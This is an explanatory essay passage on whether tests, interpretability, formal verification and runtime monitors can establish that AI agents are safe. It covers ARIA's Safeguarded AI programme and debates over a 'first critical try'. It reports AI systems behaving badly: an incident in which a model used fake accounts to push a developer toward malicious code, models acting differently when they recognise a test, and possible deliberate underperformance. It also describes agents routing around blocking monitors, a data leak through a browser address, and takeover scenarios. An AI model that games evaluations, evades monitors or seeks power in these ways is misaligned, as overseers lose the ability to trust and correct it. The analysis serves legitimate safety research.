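Somebody also has to notice the failures. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. If a checker catches a fraction *d* of failures, the bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*nd*), so catching only half the failures doubles the bound. A checker that never detects a certain kind of lie gives no bound on lies of that kind, however many tests it marks.

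These assumptions are harder to satisfy for an agent than for an autopilot, whose inputs are readings from known instruments. People give agents tasks that no tester thought of, and an agent's own actions help create the situations it faces later. The situations that matter most may be impossible to stage in a test. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan points out that no safety test has explored how a language model would behave with real power over humanity, because no model has had it. Parnas had made the same objection to the missile shield.

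Agents also change from one version to the next. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, so engineers can regain confidence only by running the repaired version for a long time. Further training can alter any of a network's behaviours, so strictly speaking the count of clean tests should start again with each version. A company might argue instead from the success of its earlier models. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if *n* products of the same method have all succeeded, somebody who started with no opinion should put the chance that the next will succeed at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten good models, the chance that the eleventh will be bad is one in twelve. Even this is optimistic, because it treats the eleventh model as similar to the others, when it is probably more capable.

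An agent may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its evidence that the company's models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. The AISI incident led to a dispute about this. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, and that newer models behaved better. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

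### Bridges that stand until Tuesday

Arvan goes much further and calls alignment "a fool's errand". He compares two rules that a model might have learned: to tell people the truth, or to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity, at exactly midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie. Both rules fit everything observable before that date, and there are infinitely many rules like the second. Arvan infers that no research can establish whether a model is aligned until it is too late. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later one.

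Arvan's argument also applies to bridges. Everything engineers have observed about a bridge is consistent with its standing for another century, and also with its collapsing next week. A colleague who has been honest for twenty years might have been waiting for a chance to steal something valuable enough. This is the old philosophical problem of induction: past observations never strictly imply anything about the future. They can still make one prediction much more reasonable than another, and the number of alternative rules doesn't determine how likely any of them is. If Arvan's argument ruled out justified confidence in an AI, it would also rule out justified confidence in bridges and colleagues.

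His remedy has the same problem. He would control AI the way societies control people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But relying on deterrence means predicting that it will keep working, and the evidence so far is consistent with infinitely many rules under which it later stops working.

The worry remains despite the comparison with bridges. Engineers know how steel behaves, and its behavior doesn't depend on the date. They can also test a bridge with more weight than it will ever have to carry and infer that it will hold lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually offers no such safety margin, because its failures come from particular combinations of events and not from too much of some measurable stress. A network can also learn a conditional rule, like the model that answered in German only when a prompt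 mentioned Michael.

The key question, then, is how likely training is to produce a model that behaves well only until it has the chance to do otherwise. Arvan is concerned because a model with bad aims would do best to hide them. That seems right, but it doesn't show how likely a model is to have bad aims in the first place.

### Telling a test from the real thing

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes a more careful argument, which applies to AI but not to bridges. It assumes that testers see an agent in only a finite set of situations, that the agent can respond to clues that it is in a test, and that there are two possible agents that behave identically in every tested situation but differently in some others. No test limited to those situations can then distinguish the two agents, however often the testers repeat it. The third assumption already contains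 most of the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional, not as a universal impossibility.

A toy example shows how this might happen. An agent has to cross a grid with deadly lava on it. Testers try 1,000 layouts, all of which happen to have blue guardrails beside the bridge. One possible agent always avoids the lava. A second wants to take as few steps as possible, and has learned to take the safe path where there are plenty of guardrails and a risky short cut elsewhere. A third has no hidden aim but relies on the guardrails to find its way. All three pass every test, and the rule of three gives each a failure rate below 0.3 per cent. In real use, only half the layouts have guardrails. On the other half, the second agent takes the short cut and the third blunders.

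Santos-Grueiro also built such a system from a real language model. After fine-tuning, the small open model Llama-3.2-3B complied perfectly when a prompt explicitly stated that it was an evaluation, but not when the prompt only implied it. The experiment shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

The most useful part of the paper is a bound on how far behaviour in tests and in use can differ. Let *V* be the largest difference between the probability that the agent acts in a certain way in a test and the probability that it does so in use. Then

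*V* ≤ √(2*I*),

where *I* measures how much information the agent's observations contain about which of the two it is in. If *I* is zero, the agent can't tell them apart and must behave the same way in both. Suppose tests and real cases are equally common, and the agent's only clue is right 51 per cent of the time. Then *I* is about 0.0002 and *V* is at most 2 per cent.

More realistic tests therefore give better evidence, and for average behaviour a gap of two percentage points may be tolerable. But 2 per cent is 20,000 cases in a million, and the shop wanted fewer than one wrong refund in a million. Three million clean tests can't establish that if the agent has even this slight ability to recognise a test and might be using it.

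### Choosing better tests

The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful. He expects companies to test AI thoroughly, as they do most other computer systems, so that it serves its owners' goals wherever they use it. One critic replied by citing two famous flaws. Heartbleed, a fault in a widely used encryption library, let attackers read parts of a server's memory and went unnoticed for about two years. Log4Shell, a flaw in a popular tool for recording what programs do, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers and lasted about seven years.

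These cases give some support to both sides. Hanson is right about how tested software usually behaves. The affected servers did what their owners wanted for years, and ordinary traffic rarely triggered either flaw. Heartbleed, for example, required a message whose stated length exceeded its actual length, which normal software doesn't send. But the flaws became dangerous as soon as somebody chose inputs to exploit them, and tests that resemble ordinary use are bad at finding such inputs.

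Testers can look for unusual situations more systematically. Yoav Hollander's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (Foretellix, August 2026) proposes applying coverage-driven verification to alignment. Chip designers already use this method, which Hollander helped to invent. Testers list the ways in which situations differ, such as the kind of action requested, who requests it and what might tempt the agent to misbehave. Each combination of these details forms a "bucket", and testers record how often they have tried each bucket and how often the agent failed there. After a failure, developers return to a version of the model saved before the problem arose, change the training, and check the result across all the buckets instead of only on the case that failed. If the failure depended on something missing from the list, they add it.

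With six such dimensions and ten values for each, there are a million full combinations but only 1,500 pairs of values from different dimensions. Each test covers 15 pairs, so 300,000 well-spread tests would cover each pair 3,000 times. If none failed, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate for every pair, and the shop would know much more than if it had drawn 300,000 requests at random from ordinary customers. The tests would still have about a 74 per cent chance of missing a failure that needs one particular value in each of the six dimensions. If a failure depends on something nobody listed, such as the name Michael, the map gives testers no reason to look for it.

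Hollander thinks the method is better suited to accidents than to attacks, because failure rates mean little once an adversary can pick the worst case. In Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), he is fairly confident that his field's tools can deal with many forms of misalignment, but much less confident that they can deal with strategic deception. He would start with a model that is already mostly aligned and test it often enough during training to catch problems before it learns to deceive its testers. That seems sensible, though it assumes that the early tests can catch the first signs of those problems.

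### Evidence from inside the model

Two systems that behave identically in every test can still differ internally. A model that lies after a certain date has to represent the date somewhere and use it to decide what to say, and an honest model doesn't. Santos-Grueiro therefore argues that testers need evidence from beyond a model's inputs and outputs. Arvan rejects this route too, arguing that researchers can study a network in only a tiny subset of the situations it might meet. But the parameters are the same in every situation, so researchers can study them to learn about behaviour they have never seen, just as a programmer can find the overflow in binary search by reading the code, without building a list of a billion entries.

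This is still mostly a hope rather than a working method. The researchers who found the "toxic persona" feature, for instance, already knew what misbehaviour to look for. Santos-Grueiro adds that nobody has yet shown how to tell whether an internal feature reflects lasting good behaviour or a habit limited to certain contexts.

Companies therefore have to combine several kinds of incomplete evidence. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped its notice. It relies on its experience with earlier models, exercises with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. It calls what each of these shows "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and the combination "very unlikely". Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that people usually combine different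 kinds of evidence informally, and that even a rigorous combination adds less than one might hope. It would add particularly little here if the models' ability to recognise tests had undermined several kinds of evidence at once.

Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR, which evaluates AI models, then examined the case for that estimate. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review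 was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the estimate mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. Tests are better suited to showing limited capability, since a model that keeps failing at a task when it has every reason to succeed probably can't do it. This is still an inference from behaviour, though, and a model that deliberately did badly would get the same score as one that was incapable. Limited capability is also a temporary reason for confidence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

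## Can proofs about the surroundings replace proofs about the model?

Some researchers would prove something about what the network's outputs can do, rather than about the network itself. The shop could try this on a small scale by letting an ordinary program control the payments. If somebody proves that this program never pays any customer more than £100 a day, the guarantee holds whatever the refund agent requests, even if a fraudster has found wording that fools it, and nobody needs to know how the agent works. The approach gets harder when people want to protect something more complicated than a ledger.

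### Code and machines that require a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed running much of the world's technology this way. They started from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. Under this scheme, the owner of a computer publishes a safety rule, and anyone who wants to run a program there has to supply a proof that the program obeys it. The computer checks the proof before running the program, so the owner doesn't have to trust the programmer or the tool that found the proof. Early uses involved simple rules, but Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to find proofs too complex for people to find, which would allow much more demanding rules.

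A checker for the proof language Metamath takes only about 300 lines of Python, and it works equally well whether the proof comes from a friendly AI or a hostile one. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write the code and the proof but never the checker. (The bug in Lean's kernel is a reminder that people have to examine the checker closely too.)

They would extend the idea from programs to machines. A chip would run only code that carries a proof. Secure hardware in a drone or a laboratory instrument would check that each action meets a formal rule before allowing it. Other rules would set who may change these rules, perhaps by a vote. Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA, and spreads the virus with drones. The design software, the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety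 before they did anything, so the plot could fail at any of these stages.

More controversially, Tegmark and Omohundro expected that the powerful systems people deploy would mostly not be neural networks. Networks would learn the skills, and AI tools would then turn what they had learned into ordinary code with a proof. They argue that networks are better for learning, because training can improve their parameters in small steps, but that ordinary code could run just as efficiently afterwards. This may work for some skills. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could typically program a rocket-steering algorithm she had discovered, but not the image processing she uses to recognise her mother. Judging refund requests seems closer to recognising one's mother. For cases like that, Tegmark and Omohundro would also allow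 an inscrutable network to recommend an action if it supplied a proof that the action was safe.

In the subtitle of their paper, Tegmark and Omohundro call this "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI means AI that matches people in every area. They base this claim on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorem), by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property of a computer cannot be proved, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find.

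The first part is right for a machine with finitely many states and an exact description, since somebody could in principle check every state. But the proof might be too long for anyone to write down. The property could then hold in every case, leaving no flaw for an AI to find, even though people had no proof of it. The theorem supports the weaker claim that people can't be certain there is no flaw without a proof.

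Even a complete proof about a chip applies only to a description of the chip. Dalrymple and his colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, reading one row over and over can flip bits in the row beside it, even though the program never writes to that row. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize this problem. They want sensors that detect tampering and erase a device's secret keys, along with proofs that the sensors would catch every physically possible attack, but nobody has come close to achieving this.

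Hardware design is more tractable. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one formal-methods specialist used a group of AI agents to build a system with verification at each layer, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The work took five weeks with consumer AI subscriptions, whereas expert teams had spent years on earlier verified systems of this kind. The specialist does not claim that other people could repeat it. Verifying a design also doesn't show that the factory followed it.

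### One action, from proposal to approval

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, generalizes the approach. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides an auditable guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof that a violation will never happen or an upper limit on its probability.

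Suppose a neural network manages the pump that fills a town's water tank. One of its proposals might go through the three parts like this:

1. The network proposes running the pump at 60 cubic metres an hour for the next hour.
2. According to the world model, the tank now holds 430 cubic metres, give or take 5. The pump delivers within 5 per cent of its setting, and the town will use somewhere between 10 and 80 cubic metres in the hour.
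3. The specification requires the tank to hold between 100 and 500 cubic metres at all times.
4. The verifier works out the extremes. The tank could reach at most 435 + 63 − 10 = 488 cubic metres, and could fall to 425 + 57 − 80 = 402. Both are within the limits, so the pump runs.

If the network had proposed 80 cubic metres an hour, the highest level would have been 435 + 84 − 10 = 509, and the verifier would have rejected the proposal. In an ordinary hour, when the town uses about 40, the tank would have reached only 470. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand why the network proposed more water. However, the verifier will reject some proposals that would have been safe in an ordinary hour, and the town needs a simple backup controller to run the pump after a rejection.

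The model gives a range for how much water people will use, and the verifier has to cover all of it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour in general this way, because it may be impossible to build an accurate model of a person that people could also understand. A range works well for water use but would work badly for a chatbot, since a person who reads advice might do almost anything next, and a verifier that had to allow for all of it would approve very little. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against "harmful" advice would need a very detailed world model, and that requiring the AI never to give advice it *believes* harmful would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

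They rank possible specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. The limits on the tank are about level 3, a handwritten rule for a narrow property. A document in ordinary language that an AI interprets for itself, such as Claude's constitution, is about level 2. They think a project can be worth doing without reaching level 7, and they list simpler ones that could start now, including computers that provably nobody can log into without the right credentials.

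One attraction of the scheme is that outsiders can inspect its assumptions. A regulator could read that the town never uses less than 10 cubic metres in an hour, and ask whether that holds at three o'clock on a winter morning. Nobody can question the assumptions inside a network this way. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the costs to fall with use, because developers could check a new AI against an existing model and specification, while thorough testing has to start again with each new system.

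### When the world model is wrong

Everything the verifier establishes depends on the world model. Suppose it certifies that, given the model, the chance of an overflow is at most one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, for instance because the level sensor has stuck. In the worst case, every such error leads to an overflow, so

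P(overflow) ≤ P(model wrong) + P(model right) × P(overflow if model right)

= 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.010001.

The overall bound is about 1 per cent, ten thousand times the certified figure. A verifier that certified one in a billion would lower the overall bound by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. If only one model error in ten led to an overflow, the bound would be about 0.1 per cent, still a thousand times the certified figure.

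Dalrymple and colleagues make a related calculation for a system that acts repeatedly. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 1 per cent and a decision every hour, this falls below a half within three days. ε would have to be about one in 870,000 for a 99 per cent chance of getting through a year of hourly decisions.

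No proof can supply ε, so engineers have to estimate it from experience. By the rule of three, showing that the model errs less than once in a million hours would take about 340 years without an error. The approach still has the limits of testing, but it changes what people have to test. A tank and a pump stay much the same from year to year and don't behave differently during tests, and a town can install a thousand copies of the same sensor and count how often they stick. Evidence about them is therefore far easier to gather than evidence about a network, which has to be tested from scratch after every retraining.

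Engineers can also reduce the damage from a wrong model. They can widen its ranges, although this leads to more refusals, and certify the system for an hour at a time instead of a year. They can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, and switch to the backup controller if the two disagree. After the hour of pumping, the tank should hold between 402 and 488 cubic metres, so a reading of 380 would suggest a leak. If checks like this caught 99 per cent of the model's errors in time, the bound of 1 per cent would fall to about 0.01 per cent. But a sensor stuck at 430 would pass this check, because 430 is within the predicted range. Somebody would have to anticipate that fault and fit a second sensor.

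### DNA synthesis and the replies to Dickson

A water tank is close to the easiest case. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification will not deliver strong guarantees about the physical world. He compares it to the calculations structural engineers use to model forces in a bridge and estimate tolerances. Engineers treat these calculations as useful approximations, whereas advocates of guaranteed safety add a formal specification and hope for something much closer to proof. In his view, physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete set of symbolic rules that such a proof would need.

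DNA synthesis, which Dickson uses as an example, shows how much depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues include a synthesiser that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among their easy early projects. If that means a machine that rejects every order matching a list of known sequences, the project is easy, because the machine only compares strings of letters and a proof about that needs no biology. But a list is a weak defence, because a gene of 1,000 letters has about 1.6 × 10²⁸ variants that differ from it in exactly ten places. Some of those variants would still do what the original does, and nobody knows which ones.

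The more ambitious version in the same paper is an AI that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a conservative limit. Dalrymple and colleagues describe its world model in one line as "The relationship between molecular structures and pathology", which covers a large part of medicine. They concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics. Dickson seems clearly right about this example. A synthesiser could instead approve only sequences already known to be harmless, but most customers order DNA to find out something new.

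Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He replied that people do know the fundamental laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers in each field already have formal models tied to those laws by experiment. He also argued that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, since people can design new ones that allow proofs. He expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026, which would make the work cheap.

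His forecast about proofs has held up very well, as the 180 million lines Claude wrote show. The point about design is good too, and it also defeats the argument from undecidability. The appeal to fundamental physics is much weaker. In the discussion that followed, one critic pointed out that nobody given only quantum field theory could work out the details of how water freezes under pressure without having looked at ice. A defender answered that a computer of unlimited power could, and that physicists know which approximations they are making at each step. Both may be true, but a verifier has to run on a real computer. Faster proving also doesn't help with undiscovered facts about human cells. The great advances of 2026 were in the verifier, but in the DNA example the world model is missing.

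Another participant, who was enthusiastic about proof-carrying code, put the limit of what can be proved in a different place. It is feasible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because that concerns the program's own behaviour. It is harder to prove that a series of ordinary requests will never set off an undiscovered bug in somebody else's database, because the proof would need an accurate description of every system the program might touch. This problem arises even in software, where the surroundings are exact, and it is worse when the surroundings include living things.

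Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI can only be a serious danger if it can make complicated plans that work reliably. That requires a good model of the world, they argue, so it must be possible to build such models. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI needs to be right about only one plan to do harm, while a verifier needs to be right about every plan it approves. The AI's knowledge might also be spread across billions of parameters, in a form that nobody can use in a proof. More persuasively, they argue that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be mistaken, and that building a world model at least requires people to write them down.

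Omohundro also explained that he wanted to protect infrastructure from AI, not to prove that an AI behaves well. Software would have no security holes, and chips would limit how much computing an AI can use or whether it can copy itself. When a critic objected that a hostile AI could build its own equipment somewhere hidden, Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. A proof about a chip in one data centre can't constrain an AI running on an ordinary chip in another. Omohundro's long-term designs require all AIs to run on one proven infrastructure, and he thought the years before that would be the most dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro's paper likewise calls for a worldwide standard that binds every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware.

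### Checking an agent's actions

Simpler versions of the idea are already in use. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks each proposed action against a rule before or while the agent carries it out. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues judged monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents. In one study of household agents, a monitor reduced unsafe actions by about 65 per cent. But the guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

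The survey's most striking result comes from a test of agents that use tools to carry out transactions. The monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks correctly and without breaking a rule. When the monitor blocked an unsafe action, the agents found other unsafe routes. Suppose the shop's rule is that refunds go only to the card that paid. An agent that can't send the money to a different card might change the card on the customer's record and try again, or issue a gift voucher to a new account.

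Part of the explanation is that the chance of the monitor missing something grows with each unsafe action the agent tries. If an agent tries ten unsafe actions during a task, and the monitor independently blocks each with probability 0.94, the chance that it blocks all ten is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54 per cent. Even when the monitor blocks all ten, the agent still has to find the right action by itself before the customer gets a refund. Dantas and colleagues call the loss of completed work the "verifier tax". They warn that the finding rests on one study and needs replication, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.

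This result is evidence against using monitors to make an agent useful, but weaker evidence against using them to prevent one particular harm. The program that limits each customer to £100 a day blocks every payment that would exceed the limit, not just 94 per cent of them, because it only has to add up payments in a record that it keeps. Across the 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues found no method that never approves an unsafe plan, never rejects a safe one, copes with long tasks, captures what the rule's author meant and still lets the agent do its job. A narrow rule can ensure that no unsafe plan is approved by giving up some of the other conditions.

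A monitor can only check the actions that pass through it. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes an agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web, with a filter that looks for sensitive information in outgoing email. The agent can still leak that information by fetching it from the database, writing it into a web address and opening the address in the browser, because the filter checks only email. McCann, who works at the company Mashin, proposes a restricted design in which an agent's programs can calculate anything but cannot act directly. They can only produce requests in a fixed format, such as "open this address", and a single checkpoint allows or blocks each one. He reports 454 theorems about the design, all checked by Rocq.

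Like the judge that Melo and colleagues proposed, the checkpoint avoids the difficulty in Rice's theorem by examining one request at a time. This design improves on adding one filter after another, and operating systems have long treated ordinary programs in much the same way. But the leak through the browser would still succeed if the policy at the checkpoint allowed the agent to open any address. To stop it, somebody has to write a policy that limits the addresses or tracks where information came from. McCann writes that a system with a bad policy "faithfully executes the bad policy". He also proves that when two governed components work together, the combination is governed, by which he means that every action has passed the checkpoint. Those actions can still cause harm together, as with the two programs that between them published a customer's address.

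To use these methods on an agent, people also have to translate their rules into a formal language, and they can easily lose some of the meaning in doing so. The methods work best for rules that are easy to translate, such as a spending limit, a list of permitted addresses or a ban on permanent deletion.

### What became of ARIA's programme

The largest public test of guaranteed safety has moved towards such cases. ARIA, the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, backed a programme called Safeguarded AI, designed by David Dalrymple, with £59 million. In early 2024, the plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI's outputs through only with a mathematical guarantee, and to show that it worked in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would persuade people internationally that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

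In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have given £18 million to one organisation to develop the machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so models would probably gain the necessary skills without ARIA's money. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple chose a formally verified firewall as the likely first demonstration. It would protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use in place of dedicated wires.

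By May 2026 the programme's goal had also changed. Nora Ammann, who now directs it, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She says the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She cites an earlier American military project in which verified software, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. The thesis leaves the older ambition for later, but still describes physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup whose combined behaviour carries a certificate, much like the water tank. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

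When ARIA reorganised its research in August 2026, it moved the programme's research area, which Dalrymple had set out in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA stated that the remit continued in full and that no active funding was affected. The programme was still inviting proposals afterwards. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, teams work in eight-week cycles to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team then attacks the software.

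ARIA's course suggests that the original plan was too cautious about the technology and too hopeful about the politics. AI learned to write proofs sooner than Dalrymple had expected, and it came to seem less likely that all powerful AI would be kept behind a gatekeeper. Other specialists seem to value the narrower work without expecting it to be enough on its own. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and notes that it can secure many vulnerable components but can't remove every risk.

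ARIA now funds a project on a model's most literal surroundings, the software that runs it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the project, Keystone, in which researchers at Imperial College London, EPFL in Switzerland and elsewhere are building verified software for running language models. Requests from many customers often share a chip, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another or let an attacker shut the service down. The researchers aim to prove that the software works correctly and keeps customers isolated from one another. If they succeed, the shop will know that no other company can read its customers' emails through the service, but the proof won't help it predict which refunds the agent will approve.

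## Does safety require perfect control at the first attempt?

The shop can use an agent whose refunds nobody can fully predict, because the shop can usually get a wrong payment back. Society runs on buggy software for much the same reason. When the overflow in Java's binary search finally broke somebody's program, programmers fixed it by changing one line. Repairs like this depend on people noticing a failure while they can still correct it. A sufficiently powerful agent might hide its failures or stop people from switching it off.

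Yudkowsky's case for pessimism relies heavily on the possibility of a failure that nobody could undo. The first critical try is the first use of a system where such a failure could happen. In *AGI Ruin* he argued that people have to get alignment right on that try, because a misaligned system capable of killing everyone would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. He did not claim that any of the difficulties on his list would defeat people who had 100 years and unlimited retries. His argument therefore depends on the number of attempts, whereas Yampolskiy doubts that any number would be enough.

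A short forum post, *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?*, connects this argument to software, which very rarely works the first time anyone tests it. But programmers can usually rerun a program a minute later, so they have little reason to get it right the first time, and their record is weak evidence about people who know they have only one attempt.

### Two spacecraft and a line of forts

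For better evidence, Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), turned to projects whose planners did know this. By 1982 the Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years and its battery was wearing out. Its designers had made it able to receive software updates by radio, so engineers on Earth sent one to change how the battery discharged. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and nobody ever regained contact.

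NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, after 330 days in space and three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test parts in a vacuum chamber and knew the relevant physics extremely well. But no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of vapour gathering in weightlessness.

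Yudkowsky's third example is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. French commanders expected an army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans crossed too quickly for that, and France fell. Although French soldiers could learn from losing a skirmish, France could not fight the war again after losing it. Yudkowsky uses this to answer people who expect many attempts at alignment because there will be many AI systems and progress will be gradual. An invasion is also gradual, with battalions crossing the border one after another, but it doesn't leave time to rebuild the forts.

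People can experiment safely only on AI systems that couldn't kill everyone if the experiment went wrong, so every safe experiment differs from the dangerous case in at least that respect. Yudkowsky compares this to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, even if they stay the same, because only the larger sum is worth stealing.

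These examples show that able people can fail when they have one attempt, but not how often they will. Viking 1 had landed safely and worked for six years before the fatal update. One reader also pointed out that the German attack, like the French defence, was a single attempt, and it succeeded. Yudkowsky's reply to such successes is that good engineers attempt only what should work according to well-understood science. He thinks AI developers are closer to alchemists, who had plenty of recipes but couldn't predict what a new one would do. The argument depends more on this claim about understanding than on the number of attempts.

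### How much carries over

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but disputes the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from failures before then. He thinks they can learn a lot, for example by building toy models of alignment failures or studying deception in systems that aren't yet good at it. He also sees no reason to expect one drastic jump from weak to strong systems, since developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases.

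The AI researcher Sam Marks made a similar complaint in 2022 and restated his view in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He thinks each level of capability carries some chance of an irreversible catastrophe, and he expects work with weaker systems to change that chance substantially. How much it helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how similar those systems are to the stronger ones.

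Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing. They usually do this by practising in lower-stakes situations that are similar enough to the real one for them to learn what they need.

Yudkowsky replies that he never denied the value of experiments. What remains is a disagreement about quantity, which a toy calculation can make precise. Suppose a powerful system would have 20 faults, any one of which would be fatal. Suppose each fault independently has a probability *t* of showing up earlier in weaker systems, where people find it and fix it for good. The chance that no fault is left is

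*t*²⁰.

If *t* is 0.99, this is about 82 per cent. If *t* is 0.9, it is only about 12 per cent, although experiments would still remove 18 of the 20 faults on average. Two people could therefore agree that experiments reveal the great majority of faults and still disagree about whether the first critical try will probably succeed.

Nobody has measured *t*. The training methods that Anthropic's automated researchers found also worked on somewhat larger models, which is encouraging for small increases in capability. But the step that worries Yudkowsky is partly a change in what an agent has the opportunity to do, which can be sudden even if its intelligence increases smoothly. For example, a company might suddenly give a model it already uses control of its servers. Testers can stage fake opportunities, but the agent may recognise that they are fake.

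Christiano shares some of this worry. He expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures may not force them to solve it in time. He concludes that this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder for science.

People might also be able to avoid some critical tries altogether. Carlsmith identifies these by asking when AI could take over if it tried. A single agent might be able to do so alone, or several might if they coordinated. Agents that never communicated might also disempower people if enough of them sought power at around the same time, for instance during a war. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single agent is ever able to take over, by keeping power widely spread and defences strong. Preventing groups of agents from being able to take over is harder, because people will probably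 rely on some agents to restrain others, as they would under the proposal to manage misalignment with agents of different aims.

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests treating "first" and "critical" as matters of degree. Realistic tests make the real event less of a first, and extra layers of monitoring make a failure less critical. The commenter also expects several critical tries, since each generation of AI may help to build the next. If there were two tries, each with an independent one-in-three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (2/3)², or about 56 per cent.

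### Ten errors in ten million actions

An agent doesn't need to be free of errors if something else catches them. Suppose it makes one error in a million actions, and takes ten million. The expected number of errors is ten. If they are independent, the chance of none at all is

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻¹⁰,

or about one in 22,000. Now add three separate checks, each of which misses one error in ten. If they miss errors independently of each other, only one error in 1,000 gets past all three. The expected number of uncaught errors is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, so the chance that any error goes uncaught is about 1 per cent. If only one uncaught error in 100 does harm that nobody can undo, the chance of such harm is about one in 10,000.

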